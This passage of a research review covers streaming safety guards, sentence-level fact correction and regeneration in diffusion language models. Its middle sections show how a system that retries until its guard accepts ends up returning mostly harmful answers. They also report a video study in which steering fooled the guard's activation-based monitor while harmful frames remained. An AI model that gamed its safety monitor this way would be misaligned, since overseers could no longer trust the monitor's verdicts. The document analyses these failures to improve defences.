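sⱼ = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (spread in unsafe + spread in safe)

where the spread is the standard deviation. If a feature averages 5 in unsafe examples and 1 in safe ones, with a spread of 2 in each group, its score is 1. The method keeps the features with the highest scores, typically 32. As the answer arrives, it multiplies each one's current activation by its score, adds up the results and stops generation if the total exceeds a threshold.

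NExT-Guard's average F1 on answers was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best competing streaming guard and 78.0 for the best whole-answer guard. Its lead came from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and no competitor passed 64. On BeaverTails it scored 81.2, behind the best streaming competitor's 84.6, and on the third dataset it was level with that competitor. Fang and colleagues chose the features using examples from public safety benchmarks, so the method may have matched SafeRLHF's definition of harm better than guards trained on other data did. The results support the idea that token labels are unnecessary, but they don't establish that this guard is more accurate in general.

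Fang and colleagues also had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. NExT-Guard tended to raise its alarms near the marked tokens, while two guards trained on token labels tended to raise theirs much earlier. The researchers attribute the early alarms to overreacting to keywords. They may be right, but all the answers contained harmful text, so an early alarm could have been either a lucky reaction to a keyword or a correct forecast. Harmless answers with the same keywords would make a better test.

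### What happens after an alarm

Most of these guards stop the answer. FreoStream blocks it and NExT-Guard interrupts it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes another guard that ends generation once the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues mention revision as an option, but their measurements of saved computation assume that generation stops. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that reads the generator's hidden states, leaves the choice to whoever deploys it. Qwen3Guard is an exception because its designers also tested it inside CARE.

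Alibaba Cloud discloses that its AI Guardrails service uses Qwen3Guard technology, which has a "controversial" category for customers with different safety policies. But a user who knows which detector a service uses can't tell from that alone whether an alarm will lead to a stop, a stock refusal or a new attempt.

At the same error rate, a guard is more likely to miss a harmful answer if the system regenerates after an alarm than if it stops at the first one, because each new attempt could produce another harmful answer that the guard fails to catch.

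### Repeating until the guard accepts

Suppose 95% of the answers a generator would write to a dangerous question are harmful. The guard misses 20% of harmful answers and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. For simplicity, treat each attempt as a complete answer, drawn independently. In 100 attempts, the guard accepts 19 of the 95 harmful answers and 4.5 of the 5 harmless ones. So

harmful share of accepted answers = 19 / (19 + 4.5) ≈ 81%

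Even though the guard catches four out of five harmful answers, a system that regenerates its answer until the guard accepts it will therefore, 81% of the time, return a harmful answer that the guard can't detect.

A retry limit reduces the damage if the system gives a safe refusal when attempts run out:

| Attempts allowed | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Safe refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 4.5% | 76.5% |
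| 2 | 33.5% | 7.9% | 58.5% |
| 6 | 64.6% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| No limit | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0% |

What the system does when its retries run out matters as much as the retry limit. If it let the sixth attempt through, as CARE does, instead of refusing, 84.6% of the answers would be harmful.

Improving the guard's accuracy helps less than changing what the generator writes. If the guard missed only 5% of harmful answers, just over half of the answers it accepted would still be harmful, because so few attempts are harmless. If guidance after the rollback instead reduced the harmful share of new attempts from 95% to 30%, only 8.7% of the answers the original guard accepted would be harmful.

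For most questions the problem hardly arises. If 12% of attempts are harmful, roughly the rate in CARE's main test, the same error rates leave about 3% of accepted answers harmful. The average harm rate over many questions can therefore be low even if retries fail on the few questions where nearly every attempt is harmful. A sensible system would treat several alarms in a row as evidence of such a question and refuse to answer.

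### When regeneration satisfies only the guard

Guidance can also make the problem worse if it teaches the generator to avoid setting off the alarm without making its output less harmful. The clearest example is in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which studied a video generator that shows each short block of frames as soon as it is ready. The guard reads the generator's hidden states. Without any protection, viewers saw an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81.

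In one experiment, the system withheld each flagged block, rolled back, and generated the block again with steering, which means changing the generator's internal activations as it writes. The researchers took the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless blocks, and subtracted that direction from the generator's activations during regeneration.

Over 359 interventions, the guard's average score for the regenerated blocks fell from 9.26 to −5.21, where a higher score means more danger. In 88% of cases, the score fell back below the alarm threshold. But the number of harmful frames shown fell by only 12%, to 40.74. The researchers had computed the steering direction from the same activations that the guard takes as input. Steering moved those activations to the side that the guard classifies as safe, while most of the harmful content remained in the frames.

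Other forms of regeneration did better, but none came close to simply stopping:

| Response to an alarm | Harmful frames shown |
|---|---|
| No protection | 46.25 |
| Regenerate with steering | 40.74 |
| Regenerate with a safe prompt | 36.51 |
| Regenerate with both and rewrite the stored context | 36.03 |
| Regenerate, with a separate check of the finished frames | 25.09 |
| Stop | 6.09 |

The separate check used a video language model that looked at the frames themselves, so steering the generator's activations could not fool it directly.

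This is only an analogy for text. A video generator can't write an apology that changes the course of its answer, and CARE's self-criticism doesn't use the guard's activations or score. CARE's answers also improved greatly when assessed by judges other than its own guard. CARE's reward-guided decoding is the closer parallel, because it chooses each new token partly by the guard's score and then has the same guard check the result. A low rate of alarms after that kind of rewriting is weak evidence of safety unless a different evaluator also finds the result safe.

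## Checking facts sentence by sentence

Retrying achieves little when the generator doesn't know the fact it got wrong. Streaming-VR, a fact-checking system, therefore has a different model rewrite the faulty sentence. Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) found in *Real-time Verification and Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* that rewriting only the rejected sentences produced answers about as good as those from rewriting everything, with roughly a third fewer new tokens. But they tested the system on answers the generator had already finished, so the experiment can't show whether correcting one sentence improves the next.

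### A different model writes the correction

In Streaming-VR, each block is a sentence. The verifier reads the answer so far and classifies the newest sentence as true or false. If the sentence is true, the system keeps it. If it is false, a second language model, called the rewriter, receives the generator's original prompt and the preceding sentences, including any corrections, and writes a replacement. The system then moves on to the next sentence.

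The rewriter receives no new evidence, only the passages or examples that were already in the generator's prompt. If the prompt had none, any improvement has to come from what the rewriter learned in training.

Plain resampling would instead have the same model continue from the same prefix. The test by Sadi and colleagues suggests that this would rarely help with obscure facts, because the model hasn't learned them. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) describes a system that flags suspect tokens during generation and resamples only those. In its main example, the generator gives the wrong token "24" a probability close to 1, and changing it to "It" is enough to produce a correct response. That kind of fix works when the generator has learned the fact but has started the sentence badly.

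Streaming-VR's formula accepts the rewriter's sentence without a second check. This avoids the risk of retrying until the evaluator misses an error, but it leaves any bad correction in the answer.

### Making true and false sentences

Ko and colleagues found no suitable dataset with a label for each sentence, so they made their own from the reference answers in two question-answering datasets. GPT-4o rephrased a reference sentence to produce a true example and inserted wrong information to produce a false one. For instance, if the reference sentence gave 7 April 2017 as the date Harry Styles released "Sign of the Times", the true example might be that the song came out on that date, and the false one that it came out in 2015.

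The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, as verifiers, separately for each dataset. Each training example is an unfinished answer in which every sentence before the last is true. The last sentence may be true or false, and a marker in front of it identifies it as the one to judge.

On test sentences made in the same way, the Mistral verifier was right 86.8% of the time for one dataset and 81.7% for the other, compared with about 50% for guessing. Real mistakes may be harder to catch. GPT-4o's false sentences are accurate except for an altered detail, while a generator's mistakes often concern facts that a small verifier hasn't learned either. The verifier's training data also included no answers with an earlier error, but it will have to check such answers whenever it misses an error.

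Even 86.8% is low for a check that runs on every sentence. If the verifier rejects 13% of true sentences and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one sentence in 43% of entirely correct four-sentence answers.

### Rewriting one sentence or all of them

The main experiment compares Streaming-VR with a method that rewrites the whole answer if the verifier rejects any sentence. Both methods used the same verdicts from the Mistral verifier and GPT-4o as the rewriter.

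The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several right answers, and QuoteSum, a dataset of questions whose answers must combine quotations from several sources. Both datasets' overall scores include similarity to reference answers. ASQA's also includes how well another model can find the right answers in the text, and QuoteSum's includes the accuracy of the quoted facts. The token counts are averages per answer and cover only what the rewriter wrote.

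| Task | Generator | Original score | Score, whole answer rewritten | Score, rejected sentences rewritten | Tokens, whole answer | Tokens, rejected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, closed-book | Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 113.6 | 68.6 |
| ASQA, closed-book | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 117.4 | 63.6 |
| ASQA, closed-book | GPT-4o | 35.7 | 32.3 | 32.2 | 100.4 | 61.9 |
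| ASQA, five passages | Mistral 7B | 33.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 101.8 | 74.4 |
| ASQA, five passages | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 106.8 | 61.9 |
| ASQA, five passages | GPT-4o | 36.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 116.1 | 62.7 |
| QuoteSum, no examples | Mistral 7B | 38.2 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 101.3 | 75.2 |
| QuoteSum, no examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 154.3 | 106.1 |
| QuoteSum, no examples | GPT-4o | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 60.7 | 44.5 |
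| QuoteSum, five examples | Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 72.5 | 54.9 |
| QuoteSum, five examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 84.1 | 58.9 |
| QuoteSum, five examples | GPT-4o | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 78.9 | 45.6 |

In the closed-book setting, where the generator answered without retrieved passages, both methods raised Mistral's score from 26.4 to 32.3, but Streaming-VR used 68.6 new tokens instead of 113.6, or 39.6% fewer. The two methods' scores differ by at most 0.2 in every row. This similarity is less informative for QuoteSum without examples, because the quotation half of the score was 39.0 for every rewritten answer, whichever model had written the original.

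Ko and colleagues report average savings of 39.8% on ASQA and 31.5% on QuoteSum. The ASQA figure is the average of the six ASQA rows in the table. The QuoteSum figure covers only Llama, with zero to five examples in the prompt. The average of the six QuoteSum rows is 30.0%.

Most of the saving comes from rewriting only the rejected sentences. If an answer has five sentences of 20 tokens each and the verifier rejects two, Streaming-VR rewrites 40 tokens and the other method rewrites all 100. A system that waited for the finished answer and then replaced only the rejected sentences would save just as much. The experiment therefore supports rewriting less text, but it doesn't show that rewriting sooner is better.

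### The choice of rewriter

With Llama as the generator and Mistral as the verifier, the closed-book ASQA score depended heavily on the rewriter. It rose from 28.4 to 28.6 with Mistral as the rewriter, to 28.8 with Llama and to 32.2 with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o still rewriting, switching to the Llama verifier gave 31.6.

Ko and colleagues tested verifiers with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, which are so close in size that the test provides almost no evidence for their conclusion that a verifier doesn't need to be large. On QuoteSum, the Llama verifier was much better than Mistral at spotting false statements written by GPT-4o, with 93.0% accuracy against 81.7%, yet the final scores differed by only 0.1. Either accuracy on invented false statements doesn't carry over to real mistakes, or GPT-4o's rewriting affects the final scores so much that it hides the difference between the verifiers.

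When Llama checked and rewrote its own output, its overall score fell in all four settings, by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. But when Mistral chose which sentences to replace and Llama still did the rewriting, the score rose in three of the four, by less than a point each time. These differences are small and have no error margins, but they fit the idea that a model is worse at finding its own mistakes than at fixing them.

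A model's uncertainty is also a poor guide to its later mistakes. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested a common detector that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The detector's signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim, and the later ones were far more common.

Rewriting lowered the score of GPT-4o's own closed-book answers from 35.7 to about 32. Ko and colleagues suggest that the rewriter over-corrected answers that were already good. False alarms probably contributed, because the verifier was a much weaker model than the generator. If GPT-4o has to replace a correct sentence without new evidence, the replacement can easily be worse.

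In the same table, GPT-4o's direct answers scored higher than the corrected answers of the smaller models in seven of eight comparisons. Ko and colleagues present a cheap generator with GPT-4o as rewriter as the economical choice for a busy service, but in four of those seven comparisons GPT-4o also wrote fewer tokens when it answered directly. On ASQA with five passages, for instance, its direct answers scored 36.0 and took 60.2 tokens, while its corrections of Mistral's answers scored 35.3 and took 74.4 tokens. Correction scored higher only for Llama on QuoteSum with five examples, where it also used fewer GPT-4o tokens.

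### From token counts to waiting time

The researchers couldn't run the generator, verifier and rewriter at the same time, so the first version of the paper infers the waiting time from the token counts. It gives the added delay as

whole answer: v + T_whole × r

sentence by sentence: N × v + T_sentence × r

where v is the time for one check, r is the time the rewriter needs per token, N is the number of sentences, and T is the number of new tokens.

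The paper puts N at seven. With that value, Streaming-VR needs six extra checks in the Mistral example but saves 45 tokens, so it is faster as long as a check takes less time than writing 7.5 tokens. Ko and colleagues assume that a check takes less time than writing a single token, because the verifier doesn't generate text. That may be optimistic, since the verifier still has to read the answer, but Streaming-VR would still be faster if a check took several times longer than they assume.

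The formulas leave out the rewriter's startup time. Each rejected sentence requires a separate request, and the rewriter has to process the prompt and the prefix before it writes anything. At 20 milliseconds per token, saving 45 tokens saves 0.9 seconds. Two additional requests that each took 0.45 seconds to start would cancel that saving.

A third formula covers a system in which the models work in parallel:

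parallel delay = the larger of v and T_sentence × r

The formula assumes that the generator keeps writing while the other models check and correct its earlier sentences, which means the generator writes the next sentence from an uncorrected prefix. To benefit from the correction, it has to wait or discard what it wrote in the meantime. Either option adds a delay that the formula leaves out.

The researchers presented the work at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 under a new title, *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*. Both versions have the same abstract, which gives no measured times.

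The first version gives two token counts for rewriting GPT-4o's closed-book ASQA answers in full, 100.4 in one table and 107.6 in another. The lower number is also the average length of GPT-4o's original answers, so it may be a copying error. Using 107.6 would raise the saving in that row from 38.3% to 42.5%, which doesn't affect the overall conclusion.

### The generator never saw the corrections

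Although the paper describes correcting text during generation, the researchers had each generator write its complete answer first. They then split the answer into sentences and gave these to the verifier in order. A correction could influence the rewriter's later sentences but not the generator's, which were already written, so the experiment in effect tested post-hoc repair of selected sentences.

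Correcting a sentence without regenerating the ones after it can create new errors. Suppose the generator writes, "Harry Styles released the song in 2016. The album followed a year later." The album came out in 2017. If the rewriter changes the first sentence to 2017, the second implies that the album came out in 2018. A generator that continued from the corrected sentence could have avoided this error. The rewriter also can't see the next sentence, so it may add a fact that already appears there.

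An older system, *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), did let the generator continue from corrected text. The model writes one sentence, turns each checkable detail into a yes-or-no question, and answers those questions from its own knowledge or from a web search. It corrects the sentence if necessary before writing the next one. In biographies by GPT-3.5, 94.5% of the facts had support when EVER used web searches, compared with 74.3% for an earlier method that searched the web and edited finished answers. EVER was also faster, taking 142 seconds per biography compared with 211 for the earlier method.

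The two methods check facts differently and collect different evidence, so the timing of the corrections may explain little of that gap. Without web searches, and with the same 65-billion-parameter Llama model, EVER led another method that revises finished answers by only 72.9% to 71.4%. Neither paper tests the effect of timing alone, which would require using the same verifier and rewriter twice, once on finished answers and once with the generator continuing after each correction.

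### How often an early error spoils the rest

The case for correcting early depends on how much a false sentence reduces the accuracy of later ones. Ko and colleagues call an answer derailed if every sentence from the first false one onwards is false. Among Llama answers with at least one false sentence, 26.3% were derailed on ASQA and 48.9% on QuoteSum. Ko and colleagues average these to 37.6% and attribute the inaccuracies in those answers to the spread of early errors.

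Such a rate can arise even if errors don't spread. Suppose each sentence in a four-sentence answer independently has an even chance of being true or false. Of the 16 equally likely patterns, 15 contain a false sentence, and in four of those every sentence after the first false one is also false. So 27% of the wrong answers would count as derailed by chance. The labels also come from the verifier, whose training examples never included an earlier error, so it may misjudge sentences that follow one.

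Chakrabarti used web search to check each claim in long answers by open models from the Qwen3 family, then compared how often unsupported claims followed supported and unsupported ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.08, because most of its claims were unsupported either way. The comparison used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which reduces the effect of some topics being harder than others. But neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so a model can get both wrong without one error causing the other.

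Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested directly whether early errors cause later ones. They had GPT-4o write biographies, put false details into the first sentence, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 83.0% in the first sentence, but only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second. Over all the later sentences, it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

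In the same study, the correlation between the correctness of one fact and the next was about 0.1, which Zhao and colleagues describe as weak. If one fact in ten is wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 19% of facts that follow a false fact are also false, compared with about 9% of those that follow a true one. The ratio of these rates is at least as large as Chakrabarti's, so the two studies agree more than they seem to about how errors cluster. The experiment with false first sentences suggests that much of this clustering does not come from one error causing the next.

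The kind of error probably matters, though. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the altered detail is Harrison Ford's date of birth, which has little bearing on the films the biography goes on to list. A wrong profession would do more damage. Sadi and colleagues found that replacing the first wrong fact roughly halved the share of answers with later errors, but they used answers where at least one later claim built on that fact. Ko and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for the idea that errors spread, but Zhang and colleagues tested simple multi-step problems and only suggested that open-ended text behaves the same way.

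Another experiment by Chakrabarti gives stronger evidence that later errors can be prevented. A more capable model followed the generator token by token, and where the two disagreed strongly, the system adjusted the generator's probabilities to avoid tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small. This reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The system never erased the original false claim, so the result supports continuous guidance from a better model more than it supports rollback.

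Zhao and colleagues found a simpler reason why long answers become less accurate: the model runs out of facts it knows well. They asked GPT-4o for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 words on their career, and 86.0% of the facts were correct. When each 400-word answer was split evenly between the two subjects, accuracy rose to 88.3%. Rolling back an early sentence can't prevent these errors. The generator would have to stop sooner or look up more facts.

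## Regenerating whole blocks in diffusion language models

When Streaming-VR corrected a sentence, it left the generator's later sentences unchanged. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that text left in place can lead the model to repeat the original mistake. They studied diffusion language models, which can revise any part of an answer. When they erased only the incorrect tokens, the model usually failed to correct them. Their system, DiVR, therefore rewrites a whole block of 32 tokens whenever a verifier predicts that the answer will fail. This raised accuracy considerably, but using the same verifier to choose among four finished answers worked slightly better, though it took more computation.

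### Filling in blanks

Masked diffusion language models start with every position masked, as in the diffusion version of VGB. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) presents one called LLaDA, which is trained to predict the hidden tokens in texts where a random share of the tokens has been masked. To write an answer, the model predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of its predictions, usually the most confident, and masks the rest again for the next step. It can use text on both sides of a gap, whereas a left-to-right model has only the text before it. Unlike VGB, standard generation never masks a token again after keeping it, so an early mistake stays in the answer.

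Oh and colleagues had the model finish each 32-token block before starting the next, so at the end of each block the answer is an ordinary prefix followed by masks. Within a block, the model could fill the positions in any order and took 16 steps.

### Finding an error doesn't repair it

The researchers first used 4×4 Sudoku puzzles with only one solution, so that a program could mark every cell as right or wrong. The generator was an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA, fine-tuned on worked Sudoku solutions.

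They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the model's hidden states whether a cell was wrong. They compared it with token confidence, the probability the model gave to the digit it chose. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong cell gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On finished grids, the probe scored 0.838 and confidence scored 0.685.

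Much of confidence's score seems to come from identifying difficult puzzles. Within a single puzzle, it scored 0.489, no better than guessing, while a detector that used hidden states scored 0.817. Confidence might therefore help a system flag difficult puzzles, but it would be of little use for choosing which cells to erase.

Knowing exactly which cells were wrong didn't help much either. In 77 failed puzzles, the researchers used the known solutions to mask every wrong cell and let the model fill those cells again. It repaired only six puzzles. They also reopened some of the reasoning the model had written around and after the first error. With the best single rollback distance for all puzzles, the model repaired 13. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best distance for each puzzle, it repaired 15.

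The surrounding text explains much of this. If the model has written in its reasoning that a cell contains a 3, masking the cell leaves that reasoning in place, along with any neighbouring digits chosen to fit the 3. When the researchers masked one wrong cell immediately after the model had filled it, the model still gave the old digit an average probability of 87%. When they masked the cell 16 steps later, the average was 96%.

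The model always took its most probable token in these tests, so it would have produced the same answer again even if the entire answer had been erased. Random sampling, which DiVR uses, might have repaired more puzzles, though a digit with a probability of 87% would still usually come back.

In *LOCKR*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) found a similar gap between detection and repair in mathematics problems. For answers that had settled on one value halfway through generation, hidden states separated right values from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84, compared with at most 0.65 for classifiers that combined 18 measures such as confidence and stability. LOCKR then reopens the region around a suspect answer in eight ways and picks one of the results. This raised overall accuracy by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points and took 1.8 to 2.6 times the usual computation. In a test where half the answers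 started out wrong, even always choosing the best repair would have given only about 73% accuracy.

### A verifier built from the generator

DiVR's verifier uses the generator's frozen weights plus a small trained adapter that modifies the computation in each layer. It averages the last layer's hidden states over the whole answer, including positions that are still masked, and a small network turns that average into a score between 0 and 1. The trained parts amount to about 1% of the generator's parameters.

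To train the verifier for mathematics, the researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A program checked the final answers. Each partial answer received the label of the finished answer it led to, so the verifier's score approximates a value function.

The training objective has two terms. The first trains the verifier to predict whether each partial answer will succeed, which DiVR needs to decide when to regenerate. The second compares partial answers to the same question, cut at the same block, and trains the verifier to score those that end correctly above those that don't. DiVR needs this ranking to choose among the alternatives.

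The first term gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, however common each is, so a score below 0.5 means that a block is less promising than the generator's average, not that it is more likely to fail than succeed. For example, if the generator usually gets 70% of questions right, an ideal classifier trained this way would give a block with a 60% chance of success a score of about 0.39.

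### The rule for regeneration

After the generator fills a block in the ordinary way, DiVR follows this procedure:

1. The verifier scores the answer so far. If the score is at least 0.5, or the system has already regenerated three times in this answer, the generator moves on.
2. Otherwise, the system masks the whole block, and the generator samples four alternatives from the same prefix.
3. The verifier scores each alternative. The system keeps the best one, or the original if none scores higher.
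4. The generator continues with the next block. The attempt counts towards the limit of three even if the original stayed.

One GSM8K question asks the price of a handbag that cost $20 less than three times the price of a pair of $80 shoes. The original first block calculated 3 × 80 as 220 and scored 0.019. Of the four alternatives, three scored below 0.4 and one scored 0.990. The highest-scoring block defined x as the price of the bag and set x = 3 × 80 = 240. This is false because it leaves out the $20, but the next block subtracted it and reached the correct answer of $220. A verifier that checked whether each step was true might have rejected the best alternative.

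For a 256-token answer, ordinary generation takes 128 passes through the model. Generating four alternatives for one block takes 64 more passes and scoring them takes another four, so each regeneration takes about half as many passes as writing the answer. Three regenerations and the routine checks would bring the total to about 2.7 times the ordinary number of passes. The ratio can be higher for short answers because they take fewer passes to write originally.

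### Four finished answers did slightly better

The main experiment used LLaDA-8B-Base, fine-tuned on GSM8K. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics), Countdown (combining three numbers to reach a target), and HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs). A verifier trained on GSM8K checked all the mathematics, and a second one trained on MBPP checked the code. The baseline was greedy generation, in which the model always takes its most probable tokens. The figures in brackets show the computing resources used, including by the verifier, as a multiple of those used by greedy generation.

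| Benchmark | Greedy | Guided regeneration | Best-of-4, same verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.7% | 78.8% (2.1×) | 82.2% (4.0×) |
| MATH-500 | 24.6% | 33.8% (1.9×) | 34.2% (3.7×) |
| Countdown | 35.6% | 47.2% (3.5×) | 49.2% (4.0×) |
| HumanEval | 23.2% | 23.8% (2.9×) | 26.2% (4.0×) |
| MBPP | 24.2% | 33.6% (3.3×) | 32.6% (3.7×) |
| Average | 35.3% | 43.4% | 44.9% |

Guided regeneration achieved 84% of best-of-4's average improvement with about 70% of the computation best-of-4 used. The gains were large on every benchmark except HumanEval, where it solved one more problem out of 164.

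Best-of-4 had a larger lead over guided regeneration with two other generators. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct, guided regeneration raised the average from 39.4% to 44.8%, while best-of-4 reached 49.8%. For Dream, a model from a different family, guided regeneration raised the average from 45.0% to 54.8%, and best-of-4 reached 59.0%. In both cases, guided regeneration used about 2.2 times as much compute as greedy generation, which was still less than best-of-4 used.

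It would be fairer to compare guided regeneration with choosing among two or three finished answers, which would take about the same amount of computation. Oh and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their GSM8K results allow a rough estimate for two answers. On 488 of the 1,319 questions, the four sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. Two answers drawn from such a set would include one right and one wrong answer between half and two thirds of the time, and the verifier would pick the right one in about 92% of those cases, compared with 50% for a random choice. That would raise the accuracy of a single answer by 8 to 10 points, to roughly 76% to 79%. Guided regeneration scored 78.8%, so on this benchmark it may be no better than writing two complete answers and keeping the one with the higher score.

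Guided regeneration also beat two search methods that rely on the generator's own signals. SR-SMC, a form of particle filtering that uses confidence, averaged 39.1% with about four times the compute of greedy generation. Prism, which starts 16 drafts and prunes them by asking the model whether each is on track, averaged 37.3% with 5.2 to 7.4 times the compute. The researchers reimplemented both methods themselves. Prism's result also depends on how it picks its final answer. The main comparison used a majority vote, which works better for numerical answers than for programs. Prism's released code instead picks the draft the model rates highest. With that rule, Prism would average 57.2% on Dream and beat guided regeneration's 54.8%, though with more than twice the compute.

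The verifier's training data mattered for code. On MBPP, the fine-tuned generator's accuracy stayed at 24.2% with the GSM8K verifier but rose to 33.6% with the MBPP verifier. However, the MBPP prompts include the tests used for grading, so a practical system could simply run those tests on finished programs.

### Changing only the signal

The gain on GSM8K could have come from the extra attempts rather than from the verifier. To test this, the researchers kept the regeneration procedure the same and changed only the score used to trigger it and to choose among the alternatives. They tuned the threshold separately for each score.

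| Signal | Correct on GSM8K | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no regeneration | 68.7% | 1.0× |
| Token confidence | 72.2% | 2.45× |
| Model's own yes-or-no judgment | 67.9% | 3.62× |
| Verifier without the adapter | 74.2% | 3.07× |
| DiVR's full verifier | 78.8% | 2.10× |

Extra attempts did not help when the model judged its own work, and judging by confidence achieved only about a third of DiVR's gain. A verifier without the adapter was trained on the same labels as the full verifier but used the generator's hidden states unchanged. It achieved a little over half of the gain, so both the training and the adapter mattered. The full verifier also saved computation by triggering fewer needless regenerations.

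The main run's score was slightly high by chance. Changing the random seed for the verifier's training gave 77.5%, and changing the seed for regeneration gave 77.6%. Both scores are still well above those of the other signals.

The threshold had little effect on GSM8K accuracy, which stayed between 77.5% and 79.2% for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The computation required rose from 1.79 to 2.61 times that of greedy generation. The threshold mattered more in Botta and colleagues' algorithm, which always replaced the rejected text, whereas DiVR can keep it.

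### Most repairs begin in the first block

Oh and colleagues traced each repaired answer back to the first block that DiVR had replaced. The true-alarm rate below is the share of greedy answers that turned out wrong whose first block scored under 0.5. The false-alarm rate is the same share for greedy answers that turned out right.

| Benchmark | Answers repaired | Repairs beginning in the first block | True alarms | False alarms |
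|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 154 | 74% | 76% | 22% |
| MATH-500 | 52 | 48% | 50% | 14% |
| Countdown | 59 | 98% | 99% | 1% |

The first block often determines how the model interprets the question. If the model regenerates that block, it starts from the question alone and can take a different approach, whereas regenerating a later block keeps the setup from the earlier ones. In Countdown, the first block contains the whole calculation, and the next one only copies it into the answer.

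The 74% figure probably overstates the importance of the first block on GSM8K. If DiVR replaced both the first and third blocks, the repair counts as beginning in the first, even if replacing the third made the difference. But this way of counting can't explain all of the concentration in the first block. The sampled answers averaged only about four blocks, so an even spread would have put about a quarter of the repairs there.

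False alarms did little damage. With a false-alarm rate of 22%, DiVR rewrote the first block of about 200 GSM8K answers that would have been right anyway, but only 20 right answers became wrong in the whole run.

Many correct alarms also didn't lead to a correct answer. On Countdown, the verifier flagged nearly all of the 322 wrong answers after one block, but DiVR repaired only 59. A better verifier would hardly help there, because the generator rarely wrote a correct alternative for it to choose. Among four finished answers per question, at least one was right for 49.8% of questions, and the verifier already picked a right one for 49.2%.

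A smaller experiment tested whether low scores identify the blocks worth regenerating. The researchers took 436 partial answers to 150 GSM8K questions and compared letting the generator continue with regenerating the latest block once. Regeneration raised the success rate by 9.5 points when the score was below 0.5, but by only 1.7 points otherwise. For scores below 0.1, it raised the success rate from 13.9% to 26.1%. The verifier's low scores evidently identified the blocks where regeneration helped most, though most answers scoring below 0.1 still failed.

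### The risk of trusting early scores

The verifier's most valuable check is the first, when it has the least text to judge. On GSM8K, it ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 70.5% of the time after the first block and 91.9% of the time when the answers were finished.

Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, found that judging drafts early can lower accuracy. They trained a similar evaluator for Dream but used it to discard drafts at fixed points. The generator worked on eight copies of an answer. Halfway through, they kept only the highest-scoring copy, made eight copies of that, and chose again at the end. This solved 65.2% of GSM8K problems. Generating eight independent answers and choosing among them with an evaluator trained on finished answers solved 75.1%, with almost exactly the same amount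 of computation.

The partial scores were barely better than guessing when most of the answer was still masked (AUROC 0.54), but reached 0.77 near the end. At least one of the eight independent answers was right for 81% of problems. After pruning, a right answer remained for only 67%, so even a perfect final choice could not have solved more than that.

Comparisons that use the same evaluator for guiding generation and for choosing among finished outputs give less consistent results. On MBPP, the evaluator reached 65.5% when choosing among finished programs and 50.9% when guiding generation. On GSM8K, the evaluator trained on partial answers was no help in choosing among eight finished ones, scoring 42.8%, so it was better used for guidance. Evidently, an evaluator trained at every stage of generation can still be bad at assessing finished answers.

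DiVR avoids some of these problems. It scores complete blocks instead of scattered tokens, and it branches only when the score is low. Neither study tests which of these differences matters. Dream's baseline accuracy on GSM8K also differed widely, at 43% in one study and 77% in the other.

### Left-to-right models

DiVR's rule would work unchanged in a left-to-right model because the verifier always scores a completed prefix. However, the verifier also averages the hidden states at the masked positions, where a diffusion model computes its predictions for the rest of the answer. A left-to-right model has no such positions, so the verifier might be less accurate there. Oh and colleagues don't test how much these hidden states contribute to the verifier's accuracy.

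The Sudoku problem is milder in left-to-right models, because rollback removes both the error and everything written after it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues told PaLM 2, a Google model, which reasoning step contained its first mistake. The model then rewrote that step and everything after it. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers across five tasks, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers chose the step at random. The model often wrote the same step again, so the researchers allowed up to eight attempts to get a different one.

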